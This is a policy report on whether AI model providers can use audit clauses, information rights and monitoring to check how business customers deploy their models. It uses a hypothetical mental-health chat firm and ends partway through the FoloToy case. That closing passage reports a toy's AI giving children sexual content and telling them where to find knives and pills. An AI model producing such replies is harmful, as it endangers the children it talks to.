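# Contractual audit rights as a way for AI model providers to oversee how their models are deployed

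## What is a contractual audit right, and what would it check in an AI deployment?

A contractual audit right lets one party to a contract inspect the other's records, systems or premises to check that it is keeping the agreement. Such rights are common in business. Software companies use them to look for copies that nobody paid for, and franchisors use them to check whether an outlet follows the manual. Companies that build AI models could in principle use them too. Their contracts bind customers to a usage policy, a set of rules on what customers may do with the models. But much of the use happens inside other companies' products and offices, where the model builders cannot see whether anybody follows the rules.

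### The supply chain

In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) call an organisation upstream if it supplies inputs that "materially enable" another's AI work, and call the recipient downstream. Their dataset, drawn from public documents, covers about 9,700 organisations, from chip designers to application builders. They describe the supply chain as more of a network than a chain, because one company often plays several roles.

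Four roles matter in working out who can check on whom. The provider develops the model and supplies it to others. A cloud platform or other reseller may sell access to it. The deployer is the business customer that builds the model into a product, a service or an internal process. The end user is whoever uses the result.

Resale is a large part of the trade in AI models. Amazon sells Anthropic's Claude models to its business customers through its Bedrock platform (Fortune, 2026), and *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) lists Google and Microsoft as resellers too. *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋* (龙), a Chinese-language account of the company's prospectus, reports that sales through Amazon and Google made up 47% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, up from 11% in 2023.

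When a model is sold through a reseller, the maker's right to audit the deployer depends on whose terms the deployer signed. Under Microsoft's standard agreement for business customers, a customer may order through a partner that sets the price and collects the money, but the customer's contract is still with Microsoft, and the customer owes Microsoft the duty to submit to checks. If a reseller sold purely on its own terms, the maker would have no right to audit the deployer. The usual fix is a flow-down clause, which requires the maker's customer (here, the reseller) to impose the maker's conditions on its own customers.

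In a hypothetical example, a small firm runs a mental-health chat service. Its app sends messages from people in distress to a provider's model and returns the replies under the firm's own name. The firm has promised the provider that trained staff review every crisis message, meaning any message that suggests the writer may be in danger. The provider wants to know whether the firm is keeping that promise.

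### Ways of checking

If the contract contains an information right, the firm has to answer the provider's questions, such as how many reviewers it employs or how many messages they read in March. But this right gives the provider no way to verify the answers.

An audit right lets one party to a contract check the other's compliance directly. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2021/915* (2021), a set of standard clauses for companies that handle personal data on a customer's behalf, the supplier must deal promptly with the customer's inquiries and provide the information needed to demonstrate compliance. Separately, it must permit audits, which may include inspections of its premises. An audit right also obliges the other party to cooperate. In 2017 guidance for its customers, Microsoft described its audits as formal and mandatory, and distinguished them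 from a voluntary review that it offered as advice.

An attestation is a formal statement that certain conditions hold, signed by the deployer or by an outside auditor. *Customer Contracting Toolkit for B2B AI Services*, by Bridge, Costales and colleagues, includes a good example in its model contract for companies buying AI services, published in 2026 by the Intellectual Property Owners Association, a trade body. An authorised officer of the vendor certifies in writing that it has deleted the customer's data, naming the categories of data and the date. This certificate is easy for the vendor to provide, but it gives the customer only the officer's word that the data was deleted.

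Technical attestation is different, despite the shared name. It is cryptographic evidence, from hardware or software, that a particular program or configuration ran. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes that hardware produce receipts for the work a model does, which could show that particular safeguards were in place. For the chat service, such a receipt might show that a crisis filter ran on every message, but it could not show that a nurse then read what the filter found.

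Monitoring is the provider's review of the prompts and outputs that pass through its systems, usually by automated classifiers. The provider can do this continuously, without visiting the firm or needing its cooperation. But monitoring doesn't cover what the firm's staff do after the model replies, because that happens outside the provider's systems.

### The parts of an audit clause

Lawyers have been writing audit clauses for decades, and the same parts recur. Three examples show how much the terms vary. The first lets a vendor audit its customer, and the other two let the customer audit the vendor.

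| Part | Microsoft | European Commission | Bridge and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Any time | Reasonable intervals, or signs of non-compliance | Once a year, plus after a security incident or when a regulator requires it |
| Notice | 30 days | Reasonable, where appropriate | Reasonable |
| Scope | Requested records and documents, and a view of the systems running the products | The data processing that the contract covers, including premises | Information on security duties, staff interviews, existing audit reports |
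| Inspector | Microsoft or an independent auditor | The customer or an independent auditor | The customer or an independent auditor |
| Confidentiality | Auditor under nondisclosure; findings serve only to verify compliance | Regulators may see the results | Not in the audit clause |
| Who pays | Microsoft, unless unlicensed use reaches 5% | Not in the audit clause | Not in the audit clause |
| After a bad finding | Customer buys the missing licences within 30 days; at 5% or more it pays up to 125% of the price, and the audit costs | Not in the audit clause | Not in the audit clause |

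The trigger in an audit clause determines whether the inspecting party needs a reason to inspect. A right that arises only when there are signs of trouble is of little use to a provider that cannot see the deployment, because the provider would have to find those signs first.

The notice period affects what an audit needs to cover. Given 30 days, the chat firm could fill its review desk with temporary staff for the week of the visit, but it would have a much harder time inventing eight months of time-stamped reviews. An auditor would therefore want past records more than a tour. Checking those records only works if the firm had a duty to keep them, and Microsoft's clause puts this duty first, before inspection.

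Auditing the chat firm raises a confidentiality problem that a software licence audit does not. A nondisclosure agreement between the companies protects licence records, which are the customer's own secrets, but the chat firm's records are full of health information about people who never agreed to an audit. An audit clause for such a service would need rules on removing names, on who may read transcripts, or both.

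The remedy is the hardest part of a software audit clause to apply to AI deployments. Microsoft can count unlicensed copies and bill for them, so its clause needs only a percentage and a price. Unreviewed crisis messages have no set price, so an AI provider would have to rely on other consequences, such as a deadline for fixing the problem (a cure period), suspending access, or ending the contract.

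### Who usually audits whom

In AI contracts, the inspecting party is usually the customer. The model agreement by Bridge and colleagues is typical. It calls the AI vendor the "Provider", even though the vendor may well have built its product on another company's model. If a university bought the chat service for its students, the university would be the customer and the chat firm the vendor. Under the audit clause, the university could interview the firm's staff and read summaries of its security tests, but it could not check the crisis reviews, because the clause covers only the vendor's security obligations.

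The drafters warn that vendors "strongly resist" on-site audits, citing competition, liability to third parties and disruption. One compromise the drafters list is to rely on a SOC 2 Type II report, in which an outside accountant gives an opinion on whether a company's security controls operated over a period of months. They accept this for routine matters but caution that it may miss risks specific to AI. Several customers can also share one assessor.

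The same agreement also requires the customer to follow the vendor's usage policy, not interfere with the vendor's usage monitoring, and respect any restrictions from the developer of the underlying model that the vendor has disclosed. But the audit clause lets only the customer audit the vendor, as one would expect in a draft written for customers.

*The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (2026) also puts audit and assurance rights among the priority terms for contracts with AI vendors, and an article in the National Law Review recommends audit rights over a vendor's security and data practices. *Contracts for AI Agent Development and Implementation (Part 2)*, from the law firm Morgan Lewis, notes that "some agreements" contemplate audit rights or compliance certifications to reassure the customer. In 2026 Morgan Lewis reported that sophisticated buyers were pressing for audit rights and that vendors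 were resisting some of the new terms. These sources are better evidence that buyers ask for audit rights than that vendors grant them.

Customers also face limits on testing a model from outside. *Silent Updates* (2026) found that six of nine model providers restrict benchmarking in their terms. Only Cohere does so explicitly. The other five have broad bans on building competing products that could plausibly cover benchmarking, so the count of six depends on a fairly strict reading of those bans.

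Audit rights usually let customers inspect vendors, because customers hand over their data and worry about what happens to it. When the data is personal, European law requires the contract to include audit terms. A model provider that wanted to inspect deployers for safety would be using audit rights for a different purpose, to look for harm to end users, who are often not parties to its contract.

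### What a provider would want to verify

A provider would first want to know who the customer is. It can largely establish this from company registers, ownership records and payment details, and an inspection would rarely add much. It would next want to know what the customer uses the model for. Monitoring can partly show this, since a mental-health service, for example, produces recognisable traffic. The provider would then want to know whether the safeguards the customer promised exist and whether they work.

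To check whether a safeguard exists, an auditor can ask to see the review desk, the rota and the software. Checking whether it works is much harder, partly because someone must first define "working". Bridge and colleagues discuss this problem for the accuracy of AI services, noting that a promised accuracy rate means something only if the contract specifies the metric, where the test examples come from, and who labels them and how. In their own template, the schedule that should contain these details is a placeholder.

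An audit finding can also go out of date. The same drafters observe that an unannounced model update may invalidate a customer's compliance certifications. In the chat service, the provider's own update could likewise invalidate its audit, because the new version might lead users to reveal different things or word its replies so that the crisis filter misses them.

The promise about crisis messages looks simple beside an accuracy rate, because it says "every". These are the records that would bear on it:

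| Record | What it would help to settle | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Messages and replies | What users wrote | The firm; the provider or cloud platform too, for as long as either stores them |
| Log of flagged messages, with the filter's settings over time | Which messages went to staff | The firm |
| Review log with times, names and actions | Whether somebody opened each flagged message, and how soon | The firm, or its software supplier |
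| Rotas, payroll and training certificates | Whether trained people were on duty | The firm, a staffing agency, a training body |
| Clinicians' reading of a sample of unflagged messages | How many crises the filter missed | Nobody, until an auditor commissions it |

The provider has at most the first of these. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI (2026)* describes the general pattern, in which organizations along the supply chain don't share what they know about risks, most likely because of commercial confidentiality.

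An auditor could quickly disprove the promise by finding one crisis message with no matching entry in the review log. A series of reviews logged on Sunday nights, when payroll shows nobody at work, would nearly disprove it too, which is why an auditor would want records from more than one source.

A firm's own records may not be enough to prove that staff review every crisis message. Suppose the service handles 200,000 messages in a month, the filter flags 1,000, and the log shows that staff reviewed all 1,000. According to those records, the firm has kept its promise. An auditor then draws 2,000 of the unflagged messages at random and gives them to clinicians, who judge that four were crises. At that rate, about 400 of the 199,000 unflagged messages were crises that staff missed. Even if every flagged message was a real crisis, staff saw roughly 1,000 out of 1,400, or a little over 70%.

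The estimate is imprecise because it rests on a count of only four. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 110 missed messages to about 1,020, so the true share reviewed could be anywhere from half to nine-tenths. To narrow the range, clinicians would have to read many thousands more private messages, and they would not always agree on which ones were crises. The provider still would not know whether a reviewer who opened a message did anything useful about it.

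## What can model providers demand of business customers today?

The standard contracts of Anthropic and OpenAI do not let either company go in and collect the records that would show whether the chat firm kept its promise. Anthropic may ask its customers questions, and OpenAI may read the traffic that passes through its systems. Both can suspend a customer quickly, so the contracts give them more power to punish a customer than to find out what it does.

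### Anthropic's right to ask questions

Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, as they stood in November 2026, customers must "cooperate with reasonable requests for information" that support compliance with the usage policy. These include requests to verify who the customer is and how it uses the service. The clause does not set a deadline for answering or require customers to keep records, and it does not mention auditors, premises or systems. Anthropic could ask the chat firm how many crisis messages its staff reviewed in March, and the firm would have to answer, but Anthropic could not send anyone to check.

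The clause may reach further than that, because a copy of the review log is also information. If Anthropic asked for the log and the matching payroll records, the request would be close to a remote audit. The firm would probably object that a request for records about people in distress isn't reasonable, and the terms don't define "reasonable". If 45 days of informal talks failed to settle the dispute, either side could take it to arbitration. Arbitrators seldom publish their decisions, so other customers would learn little from the result.

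A firm that refuses to answer Anthropic's questions risks suspension. Anthropic may suspend a customer if it "reasonably believes" that the customer or one of its users is breaking certain sections of the terms, and one of those sections contains the duty to answer questions. The chat firm could lose access even if Anthropic never showed that the firm had missed a crisis message. Anthropic must make reasonable efforts to give written notice of a suspension, but it owes nothing for the customer's losses.

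Anthropic can end the contract for a material breach on 30 days' notice, unless the customer fixes the problem in that time. It can also end the contract on 30 days' notice without giving a reason. So it doesn't need audit findings to drop a customer, though it might want them to decide which customers to drop.

The terms also shift some of the cost of misuse to the customer. If somebody sues Anthropic over a customer's use of the model in breach of the usage policy, the customer must defend the claim and pay any judgment. The usual limit on liability, twelve months of fees, doesn't apply. This gives a large customer a reason to follow the policy even if nobody inspects it, but the incentive is weaker for a small firm with few assets.

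Anthropic could fairly easily add a right to audit customers on its standard terms, since it may change those terms on 30 days' notice. Customers who disliked the change could end their contracts at any time. The lack of an audit right therefore seems to reflect a commercial choice more than a legal obstacle.

### OpenAI's right to read the traffic

OpenAI's services agreement of May 2025 relies on monitoring. It bars customers from breaking OpenAI's policies or bypassing its safety measures, and it allows OpenAI to use their prompts and outputs to enforce those policies and prevent abuse. The sections on customers' obligations contain no general duty to answer OpenAI's questions.

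The agreement's "Audit Reports" clause is for the customer's benefit. OpenAI has an independent auditor examine its own security controls, and a customer may request the latest report once a year. Where data protection law requires it, OpenAI (2025) also lets the customer audit it once a year, at the customer's expense, under a separate data processing addendum.

If a customer breaks the agreement or the policies, OpenAI may suspend its access, in some cases without warning. If a single end user with an account is responsible, OpenAI may ask the customer to suspend that account, and may suspend it itself if the customer is slow to act. OpenAI may terminate the agreement only if the customer commits a material breach and fails to fix it within thirty days of written notice.

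OpenAI has broader power to suspend customers now than under its *Business Terms* of November 2023. Under those terms, OpenAI could suspend a customer for a policy breach only if the breach was "repeated or material", and it had to make reasonable efforts to let the customer resolve the issue first. Under the 2025 agreement, any violation is enough. The older terms also required customers to evaluate outputs for their use case, "including by utilizing human review as appropriate". The 2025 agreement keeps the duty to evaluate but drops the mention of human review.

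A newer version of the agreement took effect on 1 January 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' terms. The service's machine-written summary lists a violation of the agreement or policies as one of three grounds on which OpenAI may still suspend access.

### Negotiated contracts

Large customers often negotiate their own terms, and most of those contracts are unpublished. Some may include audit rights, inspection visits or signed statements of compliance. Published terms are good evidence of what a small deployer such as the chat firm would sign, but not of what a bank or hospital chain has agreed to.

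One altered contract that is public is the version of OpenAI's services agreement that the General Services Administration, which buys for the US government, approved for federal customers in April 2026. Agencies must still follow OpenAI's policies, and OpenAI may still use their content to enforce them. But OpenAI can no longer suspend an agency simply for breaking a policy. It may do so only if the law requires it or to deal with a security emergency, and it must keep providing the service during a dispute. The agreement also removes the customer's duty to cover third-party claims.

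Some of these changes reflect the special rules of government contracting, so a private company might not be able to win the same terms. But the changes show that negotiation can weaken a provider's means of enforcing a usage policy without altering the policy itself. Anyone judging a negotiated contract would therefore need to read its remedies as well as its usage rules.

### Buying through Amazon

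Amazon's cloud business, AWS, publishes each model maker's terms in *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*. Anthropic itself sells Claude there, and the deployer agrees to an August 2025 version of Anthropic's terms, which includes the same duty to answer reasonable requests. Anthropic's information right would therefore still bind the chat firm if it used Claude through Bedrock.

Anthropic would be in a weaker position to question the chat firm, however, because it may not know that there is anything to ask about. When AWS retains prompts and outputs from recent Claude models for abuse checks, it stores them itself and doesn't share them with Anthropic, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. If its systems detect a possible violation, AWS may also email the customer to ask about its use and its compliance, and may suspend a customer that doesn't reply.

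Other model makers on Bedrock have accepted less. Cohere, a Canadian developer, receives figures on how much its models are used, but no prompts or outputs unless a customer shares some to get technical support. If a user breaks the terms, the customer must notify Cohere immediately and follow its instructions, which may include cutting that user off. This duty helps only if the customer notices the breach and is willing to report it, and a customer that is itself breaking the terms has a strong reason not to.

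Twelve Labs, which makes models that analyse video, reserves the right to investigate any suspected violation, but its terms give it no access to customers' prompts and outputs and no right to enter their AWS accounts. It would have to rely on complaints, public evidence and whatever the customer chose to hand over. Customers promise to cooperate in remedying a violation, but not in investigating whether one occurred.

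The French developer Mistral is even further removed from customers who buy its models through AWS. AWS may give Mistral information about a customer's usage, but not the content, for Mistral's business analytics and support. The listed purposes do not include policing misuse.

Microsoft's standard agreement comes closest to an exception, because its audit clause might cover the AI services that Microsoft sells. But the clause lets auditors see the systems that run the products, and a hosted model runs on Microsoft's own machines. An auditor who wanted to learn about the chat firm's review desk would therefore have to rely on the right to request records.

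### Open-weight licences

Developers of open-weight models publish the trained model for anyone to download. A deployer can then run it on its own hardware, where the developer sees no traffic. The developer's only link to that deployer is a licence, and the developer may not know that the deployer exists.

Meta's licence for its Llama 4 models binds users to an acceptable use policy. Anyone who passes the model on must include a copy of the licence, which is a simple kind of flow-down. If a user breaks the licence, Meta may end it, and the user must then delete the model. Meta has no right to question users or inspect anything, so it would depend on journalists, researchers or whistleblowers to learn of breaches. OpenAI demands even less for its open-weight gpt-oss models. They come with a permissive licence and a very short usage policy whose only firm requirement is to obey the law.

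A deployer that rents an open-weight model from a cloud platform is subject to the platform's rules. AWS (2025), for example, applies its own list of prohibited uses to third-party models, and the list includes intentional deception and unlawful tracking of people. The platform can question the deployer and suspend its access, but the model's developer still can't.

These are the main terms side by side.

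| Terms | Duty to answer questions | Right to inspect the customer | Safeguards the customer must provide | Flow-down | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, commercial terms | Yes, if the request is reasonable | No | Human review where the customer judges it appropriate | Must warn users that outputs may be false | Suspension on reasonable belief; termination on 30 days' notice |
| OpenAI, May 2025 agreement | None among the customer's obligations | No | Must not bypass safety measures | Must not let end users break the policies | Suspension for any violation; termination if a material breach lasts 30 days |
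| OpenAI, US government version | None among the customer's obligations | No | Must not bypass safety measures | Must not let end users break the policies | Suspension only if the law requires it or in a security emergency |
| AWS, Bedrock abuse checks | AWS may ask after detecting a possible violation | No | None in the abuse rules | Customer answers for end users' inputs | Suspension for a violation or for not replying |
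| Cohere, on Bedrock | No, but must report users' breaches | No | Human review where the customer judges it appropriate | Customer answers for users' breaches | Suspension or termination, usually after 14 days to fix the breach |
| Twelve Labs, on Bedrock | Must help remedy violations | No | "Appropriate human oversight" of decisions with serious effects on people | Must not let others break the policy | Suspension on reasonable belief; termination if a material breach lasts 30 days |
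| Meta, Llama 4 licence | No | No | Must tell end users about known dangers | Copy of the licence travels with the model | Licence ends and the user must delete the model |

### What usage policies ask of deployers

Model developers adopted usage policies quickly and without a common standard. In *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024), Kevin Klyman of Stanford University examined the policies of 30 developers and counted 127 distinct restrictions. He also found that developers rarely disclosed how they enforced their policies. Many of those companies have since rewritten their policies, so the survey is dated, but it helps explain why a deployer using three models may face three different sets of rules.

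A provider needs different evidence to enforce a ban on a use than to enforce a duty to provide a safeguard. For a ban, it needs to know only that the use is happening. Twelve Labs, for instance, bans medical advice and companionship chatbots, and a few conversations could reveal either. But if a customer must have a person check the model's work, the provider can't tell from the model's inputs and outputs whether that happens.

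Anthropic's usage policy of September 2025 contains such a duty. It covers consumer services in fields such as law, finance and healthcare, and explicitly includes mental health. When a model gives advice in one of these fields, a qualified professional must review the advice before it goes out, and the deployer must disclose that it uses AI. General wellness advice is exempt. The chat firm sends replies straight to its users, and its staff review only crisis messages. Unless its replies counted as wellness advice, the firm would routinely break this rule even if it kept its own promise.

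OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) set looser standards. Customers who use its agents, which can take actions on a person's behalf, must provide oversight "appropriate to the task and its potential consequences". A customer that generates synthetic voices must clearly disclose that the speech is AI-generated and require its own end users to follow the same rules. An auditor could check the voice disclosure in minutes, but would have to decide what oversight was appropriate before checking the oversight of agents, and OpenAI and the customer might disagree about that in good faith.

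The same terms reward customers who keep safety features on. OpenAI promises to cover customers against claims that a model's output infringes intellectual property, unless the customer disabled or ignored relevant filtering or safety features. Nobody has to inspect anything until a claim arrives, when the customer will want to show which features it had on. Because the promise covers only intellectual property claims, it gives the chat firm no reason to staff its review desk.

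Some providers also check customers before giving them access to sensitive capabilities. In 2025 OpenAI began asking organisations to verify themselves with a government-issued identity document before using certain models. In early 2026 it introduced *Trusted Access for Cyber*, under which it uses identity checks to decide who may use its models more freely for security work. First-time users of Claude on Bedrock have had to fill in a form describing their intended use.

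These checks take the provider little effort, since it can refuse any customer who won't complete them. But an identity document is weak evidence of how a customer will behave later, and the form records only the customer's own account of its plans. The chat firm could pass every check and cancel its night shift the next day.

### What European law adds

The European Union's AI Act regulates the supply chain directly, but most of the information it requires goes from the model's developer to the businesses that build on the model. Developers of general-purpose models must give those businesses documentation of the model's capabilities and limits, including any acceptable use policy. This duty took effect in August 2025, but many open-source models are exempt. The maker of a system that the Act classes as high-risk and the maker's suppliers must also agree in writing on what information and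 technical help the suppliers will provide.

The Act also requires some information to go the other way. An organisation that uses a high-risk system must keep the logs under its control for at least six months, and must tell the system's provider, meaning the company that put the system on the market, about serious incidents. If the chat service were high-risk and a university used it, the university would have to report serious incidents to the chat firm, but this rule wouldn't oblige the firm to tell the developer of the underlying model.

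Developers of the most powerful models have a reason to want that information anyway, because the Act requires them to track and report serious incidents involving models that pose "systemic risk", meaning risk on the scale of a whole society or market. The Act gives them no right to inspect their customers, so they have to get the information through their contracts.

Model providers have another reason to seek audit rights when customers may modify a model, and in 2025 the law firm Orrick advised including them in such contracts. The EU AI Act helps explain this advice, because changing a model or its purpose can move legal duties from one company to another. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidance, a company that modifies a general-purpose model generally becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train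 the original. If the licensee does this work on its own machines, only the licensee knows how much computing power it used. An audit right would let the licensor check the figure and determine which company must give regulators the required documentation.

A change of purpose can have a similar effect. If a licensee took a general chat system and sold it for triaging emergency patients, the licensee would become the provider of a high-risk system. The original supplier would then have to help the licensee comply, unless the supplier had clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. The supplier would want evidence of what the licensee had done and what the contract had allowed.

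### Whether a court would enforce the terms

All of these rights depend on the terms binding the customer. Peter Henderson and Mark Lemley question whether they do in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024). They argue that copyright probably doesn't protect a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or its outputs. If the developer owns no copyright in the weights, a user may not need its licence, and so would not infringe copyright by ignoring the licence's conditions.

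The developer could still sue for breach of contract, but only against someone who agreed to the contract, and a person who receives a copied model from a stranger may not have. US copyright law can also override contract claims that amount to a private form of copyright. Courts have disagreed about when this happens. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a federal appeals court enforced a software licence that restricted the use of uncopyrightable phone listings. In *ML Genius v. Google* (2022), another appeals court rejected a website's attempt to use its terms against the copying of song lyrics.

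Henderson and Lemley also note that developers had suspended accounts but had not sued for damages or an injunction over a breach of these terms. They expect bans on building competing models to be the hardest to enforce, and would rather have legislators decide which uses of AI to forbid.

Their argument is strongest for open-weight models, where the user already holds a copy. It is weaker for a hosted model like the one behind the chat service, because the provider sells continuing access, which the firm can't get without accepting the terms. A promise to answer questions or admit an auditor also differs from a copyright because it doesn't restrict copying. An audit clause may therefore be more likely to hold up in court than many of the usage rules it would help enforce.

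Damages would still be a problem if the chat firm skipped its crisis reviews, because the people harmed would be the firm's users and the provider might struggle to show that it had lost any money. The provider could ask a court to order the firm to open its records, and Anthropic's terms leave room for such requests, but this could take months. The provider of a hosted model would more likely suspend the account, which it can do the same day without going to court.

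## What can a provider see without an audit, and what stays hidden?

A provider can suspend a customer's account within a day, but first it has to find out that something is wrong. How much it can see in its own systems depends on where the model runs and who stores the traffic. The provider may have anything from no records at all to every message the chat firm sent to the model and every reply, but it won't have the firm's review log.

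### Who holds the records

The most direct way to use a model is through the provider's own API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's software send text to the model and get a reply. When customers reach the model by other routes, someone other than the provider holds the records of use.

| Access route | Who holds prompts and outputs | Who knows the end users | Who knows what happened to the output |
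|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's API with stored logs | Deployer; provider, typically for about 30 days | Deployer | Deployer |
| Provider's API with zero data retention | Deployer; provider only in exceptional cases | Deployer | Deployer |
| Third-party cloud platform | Deployer; for some models the cloud company, for up to 30 days | Deployer | Deployer |
| Reseller or application builder | Builder; provider or cloud company, depending on how the builder connects | Builder or its business customer | Whoever uses the application |
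| Customer's isolated network | Customer | Customer | Customer |
| Downloaded weights | Whoever runs the model | Whoever runs the model | Whoever runs the model |

By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs of all API use for up to 30 days, and sometimes longer for legal or safety reasons. The logs may contain prompts, responses and classifier results. Anthropic's *Covered Models*, a policy for its most capable models, sets a minimum retention period of 30 days.

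Cloud platforms make it harder for a provider to know who holds a deployer's data. A deployer can buy Claude through Google Cloud in two versions, one managed by Anthropic and one by Google. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, whichever company manages the service processes the customer's data. Amazon also offers two versions, and Anthropic processes the data only on Claude Platform on AWS. So a provider's staff could know that the chat firm uses Claude on Amazon without knowing which company has its messages.

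On Bedrock, the other Amazon route, model makers receive none of the traffic AWS keeps, and what AWS keeps varies by model. AWS's *Data retention* lists Claude Opus 4.8 among the models whose traffic AWS does not keep. For Claude Fable 5 and its successors, AWS keeps all traffic for up to 30 days, and its staff may review what the classifiers flag. For most OpenAI models, AWS keeps only the flagged traffic.

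That arrangement is recent. When Fable 5 launched in June 2026, AWS warned customers that their data would leave its "data and security boundary", the security research firm Securosis reported. Customers who wanted the model had to agree to share their prompts and outputs with Anthropic. Within six months, Anthropic had dropped that requirement and was relying on AWS staff to review the messages, although it still insists that human review be possible.

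An application builder adds another layer between the provider and the end users. If a university bought the chat service for its students, the provider would see only the chat firm's account, with the students' messages mixed in among everyone else's. Anthropic lets builders send it profiles of their end customers, but a profile contains only what the builder supplies. Some builders can also offer zero data retention to their own business customers, on terms agreed with Anthropic.

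Some customers run a provider's model inside a network with no outside connection, such as the Pentagon's classified ones. The provider learns only what the customer passes on. When users download a model's weights, the developer may not know whom to ask about its use. A cloud platform that hosts an open-weight model may not have records either. AWS, for example, exempts OpenAI's gpt-oss models from the retention it applies to OpenAI's other models.

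### How monitoring works

Monitoring starts with classifiers, programs that score prompts and replies for signs of harm. Some run in real time and can block a reply before the customer receives it, and others check stored traffic later.

Stored traffic helps a provider detect misuse that looks harmless one message at a time. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* argues that the most sophisticated misuse can spread over many sessions and accounts, so the company's systems have to compare traffic over time to detect it. Comparing traffic can also reveal that an account has begun to behave abnormally, which may mean someone has stolen a customer's credentials.

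Under Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, no employee can read the stored conversations by default. If automated systems flag something, one of a small set of approved reviewers may open it, and the access is recorded in a log that the reviewer cannot alter. The system deletes everything else after 30 days unless the law requires Anthropic to keep it.

Providers can also study traffic in bulk. Anthropic has a tool for this called Clio, which the help pages in its *Commercial Customers* describe as a way to analyse usage patterns while protecting user data. Such tools group conversations and give analysts a description of each group instead of the conversations themselves. An analyst might learn that more people were using the model for emotional support, but not that a particular firm had stopped staffing its review desk.

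This monitoring is aimed mainly at dangerous use of the model. Anthropic's list of serious misuse includes attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons capabilities, along with signs of stolen credentials. The company reported "substantial evidence of attempted misuse" over the preceding months, ranging from fraud to sophisticated cyberattacks, but gave no count. Only one of its examples involves business customers, and they are the victims of the misuse.

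The chat firm's breach, by contrast, happened after the model replied, when no one on the firm's staff read the exchange. A classifier could score both the person's message and the model's reply correctly and find nothing to report, because a person who writes that they want to die is not misusing the model, and the reply might be exactly what a clinician would want.

### Zero data retention and its exceptions

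Many businesses hold health records, legal files or financial data that they have promised to keep confidential. Providers offer these businesses zero data retention, usually after an approval process. Under this arrangement, the provider's systems discard the text after processing each request.

Zero-data-retention agreements have exceptions, which differ between companies. Anthropic still keeps the results of its safety classifiers, so it may know that something triggered a flag. It may also keep the flagged prompts and outputs for up to two years. And the agreements don't cover data a customer sends through features that need storage, such as uploading files for later use.

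According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI staff cannot read a zero-retention customer's content, even after a flag. They receive only a signal that indicates the type of activity. The exception is an image that may show child sexual abuse, which OpenAI keeps for manual review because the law requires it to report such material.

Zero retention makes it hard to connect one message with another. OpenAI acknowledges that its existing checks for zero-retention customers cover each interaction separately. In August 2026 it previewed a system called Private Safety Processing, meant to find patterns across related interactions. The content stays on the customer's infrastructure, or on OpenAI's, encrypted with keys that only the customer controls. The customer gets the full alert, while OpenAI sees only its category and severity. At the time, OpenAI was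 testing the system with early customers and planned to begin a wider rollout in September.

Anthropic reached a similar design after trying to store the data itself. From June 2026 it required 30 days' data retention for its most capable models, even for customers who had zero-retention agreements for older ones. Many customers, especially in regulated industries, found this hard to accept. In September, after working with more than 100 customers, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which lets customers store the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts. Anthropic's automated systems still analyse a rolling window of traffic, but they send flags straight to the customer, and no Anthropic employee has to review them. Until the system is ready, eligible customers can use the newer models with zero retention for their own internal applications.

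Sending the flags to the customer makes sense when a rogue employee or someone with a stolen password is responsible, because the customer also wants to catch that person. But if the customer itself is breaking the rules, it has the best evidence and the least reason to act on it. Anthropic says its usage policy, real-time classifiers and enforcement systems still apply to all traffic during the temporary arrangement. Under OpenAI's design, OpenAI can also act on an alert's category and severity, though it would have to decide without reading what happened.

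The chat firm might not need zero retention. If it handled American patients' records, it could use Anthropic's arrangement for services covered by HIPAA, the US health privacy law. That arrangement allows Anthropic to store data under encryption, access controls and audit logging instead of deleting it immediately. So a health business can protect its users' privacy without necessarily preventing the provider from seeing how its model is used, although the protections also limit who at the provider may look at the data.

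### What complete logs leave out

Suppose the chat firm uses the provider's own API with full logging, and the contract lets the provider use those logs to check the firm's promise about crisis messages. Without visiting the firm, the provider could run its own crisis classifier over the 200,000 messages from the earlier example and ask the firm how many reviews it had done. If the classifier found about 1,400 crises and the firm reported 1,000 reviews, the provider would have good reason to think the firm's filter was missing people.

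That is an advantage over having clinicians read a random sample. But the provider's classifier would make mistakes too, so someone qualified would still have to check a sample of its results. The provider would also have to act quickly, because with logs that last 30 days, it could not recount March's messages in June.

If the firm instead answered that staff had reviewed 1,400 messages, the provider could not tell whether this was true. The provider's logs end when a reply leaves its servers, so they would not show whether a nurse opened a message or called the user or an ambulance.

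The logs may not even include every message. A careful firm might send the most alarming ones directly to a person instead of the model. The provider would then see the conversation stop, just as it would if the user had given up and closed the app.

Agents leave a longer record, but with similar gaps. Several of Anthropic's developer tools run on the customer's side. The model can request to run a command, edit a file or operate a computer, but the customer's software carries out the request, and files and screenshots stay in the customer's environment. If the chat firm gave the model a tool for booking calls with a counsellor, the provider's logs might show the request and the software's response that it had booked the call, but they would not show whether the counsellor phoned.

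A deployer may also use several suppliers. The crisis filter could run on one company's model and the conversation on another's, while the review desk uses a third company's software. Each supplier would hold logs of its own part, and only the chat firm could combine them.

### FoloToy and the talking bear

In the best-documented case of a model provider cutting off a business customer over safety, OpenAI cut off FoloToy, a Singapore company that sold a $99 teddy bear called Kumma. The bear talked to children through an AI model. In November 2025 the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, reported what the bear had told its testers. According to Landymore's *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives*, the bear explained sexual fetishes at length while running on its default model, OpenAI's GPT-4o. When testers switched it to a model from Mistral, it told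 them where to find knives, pills and matches.

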